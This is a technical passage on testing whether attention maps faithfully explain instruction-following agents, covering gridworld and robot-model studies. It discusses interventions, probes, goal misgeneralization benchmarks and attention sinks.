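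Repeating this for every cell gives a map of interactions for one word, which a researcher can compare with the word's attention map. For a six-word command on gSCAN's 36 cells, testing every word with every cell takes 259 runs of the network per step, including the runs that delete only a word, only a cell or nothing. This is very little computation for a network of this size. The attention map may contain a false attribution where a bright cell has no interaction with the word, and an omission where a dark cell has a large one.

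The interaction doesn't show which ball the word refers to, because it is the same for both. If the researcher masks the blue ball instead, only one ball remains, and the agent finds it with or without the word "red". The probability of the right action is then 0.9 for both instructions, so the interaction is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.9, which is again 0.4. Masking under the full instruction does distinguish the balls, since it lowers the probability by 0.7 for the red ball and leaves it unchanged for the blue one. The word matters only when there are two balls to choose between, so an attention map for "red" that was bright on both might be faithful.

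The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In the example where it was zero using probabilities, it would be about 0.4 using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results and be cautious about small interactions.

Zhu and colleagues ran agents under three of the four conditions this test needs: with nothing masked, with the nouns masked and with the named objects masked. They did not mask both at once. That fourth condition would show how much of the nouns' effect depends on the agent seeing the objects they name.

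### Unfamiliar inputs, redundant cues and memory

All these tests use inputs that the agent may never have seen in training. After a blur or an erased word, an agent might choose badly because the input looks strange rather than because it needed the missing information. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by erasing words both by deleting them and by replacing them with a neutral token, then averaging the results, but both methods still produce unusual instructions.

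In a gridworld, a researcher can often avoid the problem by making changes that yield another ordinary task. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the instruction does this, and it also gives the researcher a definite prediction to test, that the agent should now go to the blue ball. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with navigation agents, replacing nouns with other nouns chosen at random. The transformer agents did worse with the wrong nouns than with masked ones, which suggests that they were using the nouns to decide what to look for.

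The opposite error arises when the input contains the same information twice. Suppose an agent can find the goal from either of two landmarks, and chooses the right action with probability 0.9 if it sees at least one and 0.3 if it sees neither. Masking one landmark at a time changes nothing, so a saliency map would show neither as important. Masking both lowers the probability by 0.6. The interaction between them is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3, or −0.6, and a large negative value is a sign of redundancy. Testing all pairs is feasible on a small grid, but the number of combinations grows quickly if the information appears in three or more places.

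Memory can also be a redundant cue. When Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent prepared a winning shot, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and dark on the ball. They explain that the ball's path is predictable, so the agent does not need to look at the ball in every frame. Their method leaves earlier frames unblurred, so the agent may still have relied on the ball's position in those frames. The dark ball therefore means only that the agent could do without seeing it in the current frame.

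A more general problem is that the effects of a change can spread over several steps. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods that change a classifier's input cannot be applied unchanged to agents, because agents act in sequence and have goals and plans. If a change to the scene alters the first action, the agent sees different things from then on, and later differences in its behavior may come from its new position rather than the original change.

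Chen and colleagues' replay prevents this by keeping the agent on its original path. But an agent with half an instruction then has to follow a route it might not have chosen, which again makes its situation unusual. Running the test twice also helps, once with the word erased from the start and once with it erased only at the current step. If the probability of the right action falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in the first case but only to 0.88 in the second, the agent is using the word mainly from memory, and the current attention map can't be expected to show the word's influence.

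### Interventions on robot models

Researchers now apply such tests to vision-language-action models, large networks that control a robot from camera images and an instruction. *VLA-Trace* (2026) combines several of them. It uses attention knockout, which blocks selected attention links, and measures how much of the attention from the robot's actions falls on the target object. It also plots attention from each word of the instruction to the image, and keeps these maps separate from those for actions because the regions a model uses to produce an action may differ from those it linked to the words earlier.

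*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) addresses redundancy with a probabilistic framework for separating the parts of the input that cause a model's action from those that are only statistically related to it.

Activation patching replaces some of the network's internal values with values from another run, such as one with a different instruction, and records how the action changes. Testing every part of such a large model this way takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use approximations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined one of these, attribution patching, which estimates the same effect from gradients.

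The study compared the two methods on two robot models. This comparison is more informative than one between attention and saliency because one of the methods is an actual intervention. The estimates closely matched the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, where they were particularly unreliable in the early layers. Someone who checked the approximation only on GR00T N1.7 would have had good reason to trust it and would have been misled about π0.5.

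## Whether gridworld results carry over to richer environments

A method that worked on one of two large robot models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, failed on the other, even though both take the same kinds of input. A gridworld agent and a robot with cameras have far less in common. Gridworlds also leave out many of the things that make attention maps hard to interpret, so a map that does well in a gridworld hasn't been tested on them.

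### Cells that list their contents

The BabyAI agent receives three numbers for each cell, including one for the type of object and one for its colour. To find something red, a network only has to learn which colour number goes with the word. A camera image has no such number. Its pixels depend on an object's colour, shape, distance and lighting all at once, and the network has to separate these before it can match any of them to a word. Sikarwar and colleagues list this difference among the limitations of their work.

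ReaSCAN, the gridworld Sikarwar and colleagues studied, provides a small example of how information can be lost when two objects share a cell. Its boxes can enclose other objects, and when an object sits in the top left corner of a box, the original encoding adds the numbers representing the two. A red circle in the corner of a blue box therefore has the same colour and shape numbers as a blue circle in the corner of a red box, so no network could tell the two cases apart from that cell alone. Sikarwar and colleagues gave boxes their own colour and size numbers, and their agent's score on commands that combine "same size as" with "inside of" rose from 72.7% to 86.0%.

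Separating the attributes also matters for attention maps. Spilsbury and Ilin's best network scored 0.951 on held-out goals, while a similar network that joined colour and type in a single vector scored 0.069. The result shows that a network can learn clean links between words and attributes that someone has already separated, but not whether it would find those attributes in an image.

Objects in images also have no cell of their own. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which predict a short video of the near future along with the robot's movements. One such model, OpenWAM, divides the view from the robot's head camera into 80 patches. In a typical test scene, about 7 patches belong to the object named in the instruction, 7 to other objects and 66 to the background. An object covers only about 39% of each patch it appears in, on average.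 A bright patch in the attention map at the edge of a cup could reflect the cup, the table or the shadow between them, and no simulator records which of these the network used.

### What a position's vector contains

The convolutional encoder in the gSCAN agent already mixes the contents of nearby cells. In a deep network that processes words and images together, the vector at a position can also contain information from the instruction. Ji and colleagues measured how much of this information it contains.

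One study used scenes in which two instructions, such as "Grasp and lift the white shoe" and "Grasp and lift the brown shoe", share the same first image. For each of 270 places in the network, it trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector for one image patch and predicts whether the patch belongs to the instructed object. A probe with information only about the objects' appearance would be right 50% of the time, because each shoe is the target under one instruction but not the other.

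In the released version of OpenWAM, which often ignores instructions, the probes averaged 51.5%. In a version trained on demonstrations of both instructions for the same scene, they averaged 77.5% and reached at least 90% in 91 of the 270 places. Because the pixels were identical, any difference the probes detected had to come from the words.

In the second version, a patch on the white shoe contains information about both the shoe's appearance and whether it is the target. If a later layer gives that patch a high attention weight, the network may be responding to the information about the target. In that case, the word "white" would have had its effect in an earlier layer, but the later layer's map would look the same as if the network were picking out white things. The clear interpretation of each weight in the RefEx network depended on there being only one attention layer, so it can't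 be assumed for a network with 30.

### Levels that do not need the instruction

In some gridworld levels, the agent can ignore the instruction. In BabyAI's GoToRedBall, the room contains one red ball and several other objects, and the instruction is always to go to the red ball. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) notes that an agent can solve this level using only what it sees. The level's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Ball*, also states that the level does not use language. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues listed the skills that each level requires, and for this one they left out understanding "go to" instructions.

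An agent needed between 50,000 and 62,000 demonstrations to reach 99% success on GoToRedBall, where the instruction never changes. It needed between 148,000 and 193,000 on GoToLocal, where the instruction can name any colour and type of object. Some of the extra demonstrations presumably went into learning to recognise more kinds of target, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much an agent can avoid learning when the instruction is fixed.

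In GoToRedBall, the attention map for the word "red" could look excellent, bright on the red ball in every episode, simply because the agent always goes there. Replacing the instruction with random words would probably change neither the map nor the action, and this takes a minute to check.

Varying the instruction doesn't always solve the problem. In the level described in Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Blue Ball*, the instruction names either the red ball or the blue ball, but the room contains only one ball that is red or blue. An agent that goes to that ball will always succeed, whichever colour the instruction names. An attention map that marked the ball without using the words would likewise get a perfect score for both "red" and "blue". Putting both a red ball and a blue ball in the room would show that the map ignores the instruction.

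Żołna and colleagues describe a related shortcut in a network they trained to judge whether an episode fits an instruction, using episodes paired with the wrong instruction as negative examples. If the wrong instruction names an object that isn't in the room, the network can reject the pair without using the agent's actions. Tests that swap words in an instruction can have the same flaw. An agent told to find a blue key in a room without one may behave differently only because nothing matches, so the new instruction should name another object that is present.

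### Two targets that coincide in training

An agent may not need an instruction, even in a complicated scene, if its training always paired that scene with the same task. This can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that only happened to coincide with the intended goal during training.

Results on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, show how large the effect can be. Ji and colleagues tested three models on LIBERO and on a variant, LIBERO-CF, which keeps the familiar scenes but changes the instruction to a different task that is also possible there. The last two columns of the table show how often each model followed the new instruction and how often it carried out the task it had learned for that scene.

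| Model | Success on original tasks | New instruction carried out | Old task carried out instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 94.0% | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 89.0% | 12.3% | 48.1% |
| InternW0-Δ | 96.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

OpenWAM's 94% is almost no evidence that it follows instructions. The same problem appeared with a real robot. Three models learned from demonstrations of pressing a red button, with a green and a blue button also on the table. When asked to press green or blue, two failed in all ten trials and the third succeeded in four.

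If someone had drawn attention maps for the button task using the training scenes, a map highlighting the red button would fit the instruction "press the red button". It would also fit a robot that presses the red button whatever it is told. The map might even be faithful for that robot, since it does rely on the red button, but the map wouldn't show that the robot attends to the button because of the word "red".

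Hanjie and colleagues prevented one form of this problem in MESSENGER by including games where counting which words and entities occur together can't reveal the right pairing. In a gridworld, researchers can take that kind of precaution by choosing what to put on the grid. With recorded robot data it can be impossible, because they can't always return to the original scene and collect a second demonstration with a different instruction.

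### When the simulator's answer is not the only one

Even in a gridworld, the training data may not determine what an instruction means. Sikarwar and colleagues found an example in ReaSCAN. The longest training commands have the form "walk to the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder and in the same column as a green circle". One test, C2, replaces "and" with a second "that is", so the command ends with "a blue cylinder that is in the same column as a green circle".

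In English, the last phrase now describes the cylinder instead of the square. Suppose the grid contains these objects:

| Object | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Green circle | 6 | 5 |
| First blue cylinder | 2 | 5 |
| Second blue cylinder | 4 | 1 |
| First red square | 2 | 3 |
| Second red square | 4 | 5 |

Only the first cylinder shares a column with the circle, so the C2 command refers to the first red square, which is in that cylinder's row. If "that is" meant "and", the target would be the second red square, which shares a row with a blue cylinder and a column with the circle.

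An agent can't learn from the training set that "that is" attaches to the nearest noun and "and" attaches to the first. In the training examples, "that is" always comes after the first object and "and" always comes after the second description, and both add a condition on the object the agent has to find. Sikarwar and colleagues illustrate the problem from the agent's side by replacing the two connectors with the nonsense words "tafyo" and "axyo".

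Their agent scored 27.3% on C2. To find out what it was doing, they changed the second "that is" in every C2 command back to "and" and ran the agent again. Its predictions for the two versions matched 93% of the time, so it was evidently treating the two connectors as equivalent. It got 99% of the "and" versions right. An agent trained with some C2 commands added to the data scored 85.6% on commands with one more "that is", which suggests that it could learn the structure.

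In the example, the agent would walk to the second red square, and a faithful map would probably be bright there. Soft F1 would give that map zero, because the simulator lists the first square as the target. The simulator's target matches what the instruction means in English, but the agent's reading fits its training data equally well. A low score on C2 therefore shows a gap in the training data and should not count against the map.

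This case was found because someone could list all the command structures and see which ones the training set left out. Human-written instructions contain many more such ambiguities, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### How much a matching map proves

An agent that reliably walks to the right object in a gridworld must have located it, so information about the object's position is likely to be present in many parts of the network. An attention map may well mark the object, and score well, whether or not the agent's action depends on that map.

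Bayes' rule shows what follows. The odds that the agent uses its map, after an observation, are

odds after = odds before × P(observation if used) / P(observation if not used)

The probabilities in the table are invented, and the last column assumes that using the map and not using it were equally likely to begin with.

| Observation | If the map is used | If it is not used | Probability of use afterwards |
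|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds and the map marks the target | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| The agent goes to a wrong object and the map marks that object | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| The agent succeeds but the map misses the target | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |

A matching map on a successful episode moves the probability from 50% to 53%. More episodes add very little, because a network that marks the target without using the mark will do so in scene after scene for the same reason. Raising the ratio 0.95/0.85 to the 100th power for 100 scenes gives odds of more than 60,000 to 1, but that calculation wrongly treats the scenes as independent.

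The training method that Ji and colleagues propose comes close to a real case of an unused map. During training, they attach a small readout that has to mark the instructed object on the grid of patches, and they remove it before the robot acts. The readout's map is trained to match the target, and the action can't depend on it, because by then it no longer exists. (The method worked well, raising OpenWAM's success on LIBERO-CF from 5.1% to 65.1%, because it changed the vectors that both the readout and the rest of the network use.)

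Errors are more informative than successes. If the agent walks to the blue ball by mistake and its map is bright on the blue ball, that is hard to explain unless the map and the action are related. When the gSCAN agent made errors on red squares, its map marked the correct target about half of the time. This counts against the idea that the map determines where the agent goes, although in some of those cases the agent may have picked the right square and then failed to reach it.

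A common cause could still produce the match on errors, so the figure in the second row is no higher than 75%. Overwriting the attention weights can distinguish the two hypotheses much better.

### The case for simple environments

Despite these limits, gridworlds are still a good place to start testing attention maps, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in each cell and can change one object while keeping everything else the same. Both are harder in richer simulators.

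For their test set, RoboTwin-IF, Ji and colleagues wanted scenes where several instructions are possible from the same starting image. This required several judgements that a gridworld doesn't need, though the choices they made are sensible. In a gridworld, "the smallest mouse" is the one with the lowest size number. In a rendered scene, a nearer mouse can look larger than a bigger one further away, so they require the visible areas to differ by a factor of at least 1.12. An object has to cover at least 60 pixels to count as visible, and "left of" requires a separation of at least 8 pixels. They also dropped 1,056 tasks because the description didn't pick out exactly one object.

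The other main argument is that if a map fails in a gridworld, there is no reason to trust it in a harder setting. If a method can't find the relevant cell when there are only 36, the colours are labelled and the experimenter has planted the one cue that matters, its user should have to explain why it would do better on photographs. This seems right for methods that are meant to work in general. It's less convincing as a criticism of one trained network, because a small agent can have peculiarities that a larger one doesn't share. The argument also depends on the test being fair, since a low soft F1 for a faithful map doesn't mean the map has failed.

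An attention map that passes a faithfulness test in a gridworld may still be unfaithful in a richer environment, but passing justifies a harder test. The method of testing is the most useful thing to carry over from gridworlds.

### Two instructions at the same fork

Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *NAVBIND*, do this for navigation through simulated buildings. They look for pairs of recorded routes that share a stretch and then split at a fork. They keep the part of one instruction that describes the route up to the fork and attach either its original ending or the ending from the other route. The agent replays the recorded route to the fork and then receives one of the two instructions, so its view and memory of the journey are the same in both cases. For example, one instruction might end with turning left and the other with going up the stairs.

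This gave 3,252 test situations. The researchers compared the next four actions under the two instructions and also measured the agent's preferences, which can shift without changing the action. For each branch, they calculated

d = log p(branch's actions, matching instruction) − log p(branch's actions, other instruction)

averaged over the actions in the sequence. A value of zero means that the matching instruction makes the right actions no more likely.

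They then drew two kinds of map over the image. One shows the attention weights, and the other uses gradients to show how strongly the probability of the correct actions depends on each weight. For each kind, they marked the brightest quarter of the map under each instruction, then divided the area marked both times by the area marked at least once. This overlap is 1 for identical maps and would be about 0.14 for two unrelated maps.

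| Model | Reported success rate | Same actions under both instructions | Average d | Overlap of attention maps | Overlap of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 0.013 | 0.860 | 0.454 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 0.836 | 0.602 | 0.420 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 0.364 | 0.727 | 0.760 |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 0.441 | 0.728 | 0.786 |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate, but at the fork, the matching instruction made the correct actions only about 1% more likely for it, compared with 131% for StreamVLN. Success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether these agents follow instructions, as it was in GoToRedBall.

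The attention maps are consistent with this, changing least in Uni-NaVid and most in StreamVLN. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but the same pattern appears within StreamVLN, whose maps overlapped more when its actions stayed the same.

The gradient maps are harder to interpret. Uni-NaVid's overlap is almost as low as StreamVLN's, although only one of the two models nearly ignores the instruction. This may be because the two gradient maps are computed for different actions, turning left under "turn left" and walking forward under "go up the stairs". These maps could differ even in an agent that never read the instruction. The attention comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same sequence of actions under both instructions.

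Sun and colleagues also checked when StreamVLN's attention changes. When the two correct routes first differed at the third action, the overlap fell from 0.657 at the first action to 0.578 at the third, then rose to 0.602. When they first differed at the second or fourth action, the overlap was also lowest at that action. One would expect this if attention had something to do with the choice. But in 2,498 of the 3,252 situations, the routes differed from the first action, and the overlap was lowest at the third.

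Another of their comparisons suggests that the maps depend heavily on things other than the words. They kept the ending of the instruction but changed the route StreamVLN had taken to the fork, along with the text describing that route. The overlap was 0.430, lower than the 0.602 when they kept the route and changed the ending. Small differences in the agent's view could account for part of this. Even so, someone who attributed the difference between two maps from different episodes to the instruction would often be wrong.

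Sun and colleagues state that the overlap doesn't show whether the marked regions are relevant to the instructed branch or cause the action. Their setup would make a causal test fairly easy. One could run the agent with "turn left", replace its attention weights with those from "go up the stairs", and see which way it goes.

### Attention to the words that matter

Ji and colleagues asked whether a model is more likely to succeed when it attends more to the words that distinguish one instruction from another, such as "white" and "brown" in the shoe example. OpenWAM computes attention weights from each image patch to the words, in 30 layers with 24 heads each. The researchers averaged the weight on the distinguishing words over all patches, heads and layers, and compared this average with the number of successes in 20 attempts.

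The test used 24 instructions and two versions of the model, the released one and one trained on paired demonstrations, which gave 48 observations. The attention weight on the distinguishing words did not help predict success. Spearman's ρ between the two, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.010, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.250 to 0.212.

A relationship could still exist, because the interval allows for a modest correlation in either direction, and pooling the two versions could hide a correlation within each. But comparing the versions also suggests there isn't one. Training raised success from 7.2% to 44.9% on the 36 instructions of the wider test panel, while the average weight on the distinguishing words went from 0.147% to 0.138%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A version trained for longer on more data put about 21% less weight on such words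 than the released model. OpenWAM trained with the removable readout, which the researchers tested on LIBERO-CF, put about 17% more weight on them.

The same weights can be shown as word maps, which shade each patch by its weight on a chosen word. Ji and colleagues measured how much brighter these maps were on the instructed object than on the alternatives. The difference averaged about 1% in the released model and about 12% after training on paired demonstrations. Yet this measure, taken over layers 1 to 10, also failed to predict which instructions would succeed, with a correlation of −0.021.

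What did matter was in the vectors. Take two objects, A and B, and let Δ_A be the vector at A minus the vector at B when the instruction asks for A. Let Δ_B be the same difference when it asks for B. Then

I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2

isolates the part that depends on the instruction, because everything that stays the same cancels out. In one layer of OpenWAM, I had an average length of 3.4. The part that doesn't change with the instruction, (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2, had a length of 26.1. It includes the objects' appearance as well as any preference the model learned for one of them.

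Ji and colleagues suspected that the instruction's part of the vectors, I, was present but too weak to override the model's default behaviour. They added 32 times I to the instructed object's vectors, without training the model further. Success on a set of LIBERO-CF pick-up tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. A change this large takes the vectors well outside their usual range, but it evidently moved the robot towards the right object.

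This is the clearest example so far of information that an attention map leaves out. The released model already had a signal for the instructed object in the vectors that the attention weights multiply, and strengthening that signal changed what the robot did. The weights may still matter, because changing the vectors in one layer can also change the attention in the next. Ji and colleagues did not change the attention weights alone, and they say their correlations can't show what would happen if someone did.

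### Attention sinks and grounding heads

OpenWAM gave the distinguishing words less than 0.2% of its attention weight on average in the RoboTwin-IF scenes and about 11% on LIBERO-CF. Large transformers often have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the weight without carrying relevant content. The first token of a text is a common one. Softmax makes sinks likely because each head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. If the sink's vector is short, putting weight there has little effect on the head's output. The averages don't show how much of OpenWAM's weight went to sinks and how much to ordinary words.

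If a sink stays in a heat map, everything else looks dark. Removing it and rescaling the rest can make tiny differences look decisive. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.994, "red" has 0.004 and "ball" has 0.002. After the sink is removed and the rest rescaled, "red" appears to get 67% of the attention and "ball" 33%, although together they received less than 1%. Ji and colleagues avoided this distortion by leaving the weights as they were.

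Image patches can also act as sinks, which would affect comparisons like the one at the route forks. If each map has 400 patches and the brightest 100 count as marked, two unrelated maps will have an overlap of about 0.14. If 50 of the marked patches are sinks that are bright under any instruction, and the other 50 are unrelated between the two maps, the overlap will be about 0.40. Sinks could account for some of the overlap in the navigation models. Leaving the patches that stay bright under every instruction out of both maps would show how much.

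Averaging over heads causes the opposite problem, because it can hide a head that does link words to places, known as a grounding head. Suppose all 24 heads in a layer give a word the same weight at the non-target object. If one head gives the word three times that weight at the target and the other 23 give it the same weight at both objects, the averaged map is only about 8% brighter at the target (26/24). The 12% that Ji and colleagues measured could therefore come from a small preference in many heads or a strong one in a few, and they note that their averages can't rule out effects in particular heads or layers.

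Inspecting the heads one by one raises the same selection problem that limited Perincherry and colleagues' maps. OpenWAM has 720 heads, and some will probably mark the right object by chance in any small set of scenes. It is safer to choose the heads on one set of scenes and test them on another where the instructed object differs from the habitual one. Blocking only those heads should then make the robot revert to the habitual object, while blocking the same number of other heads should not.
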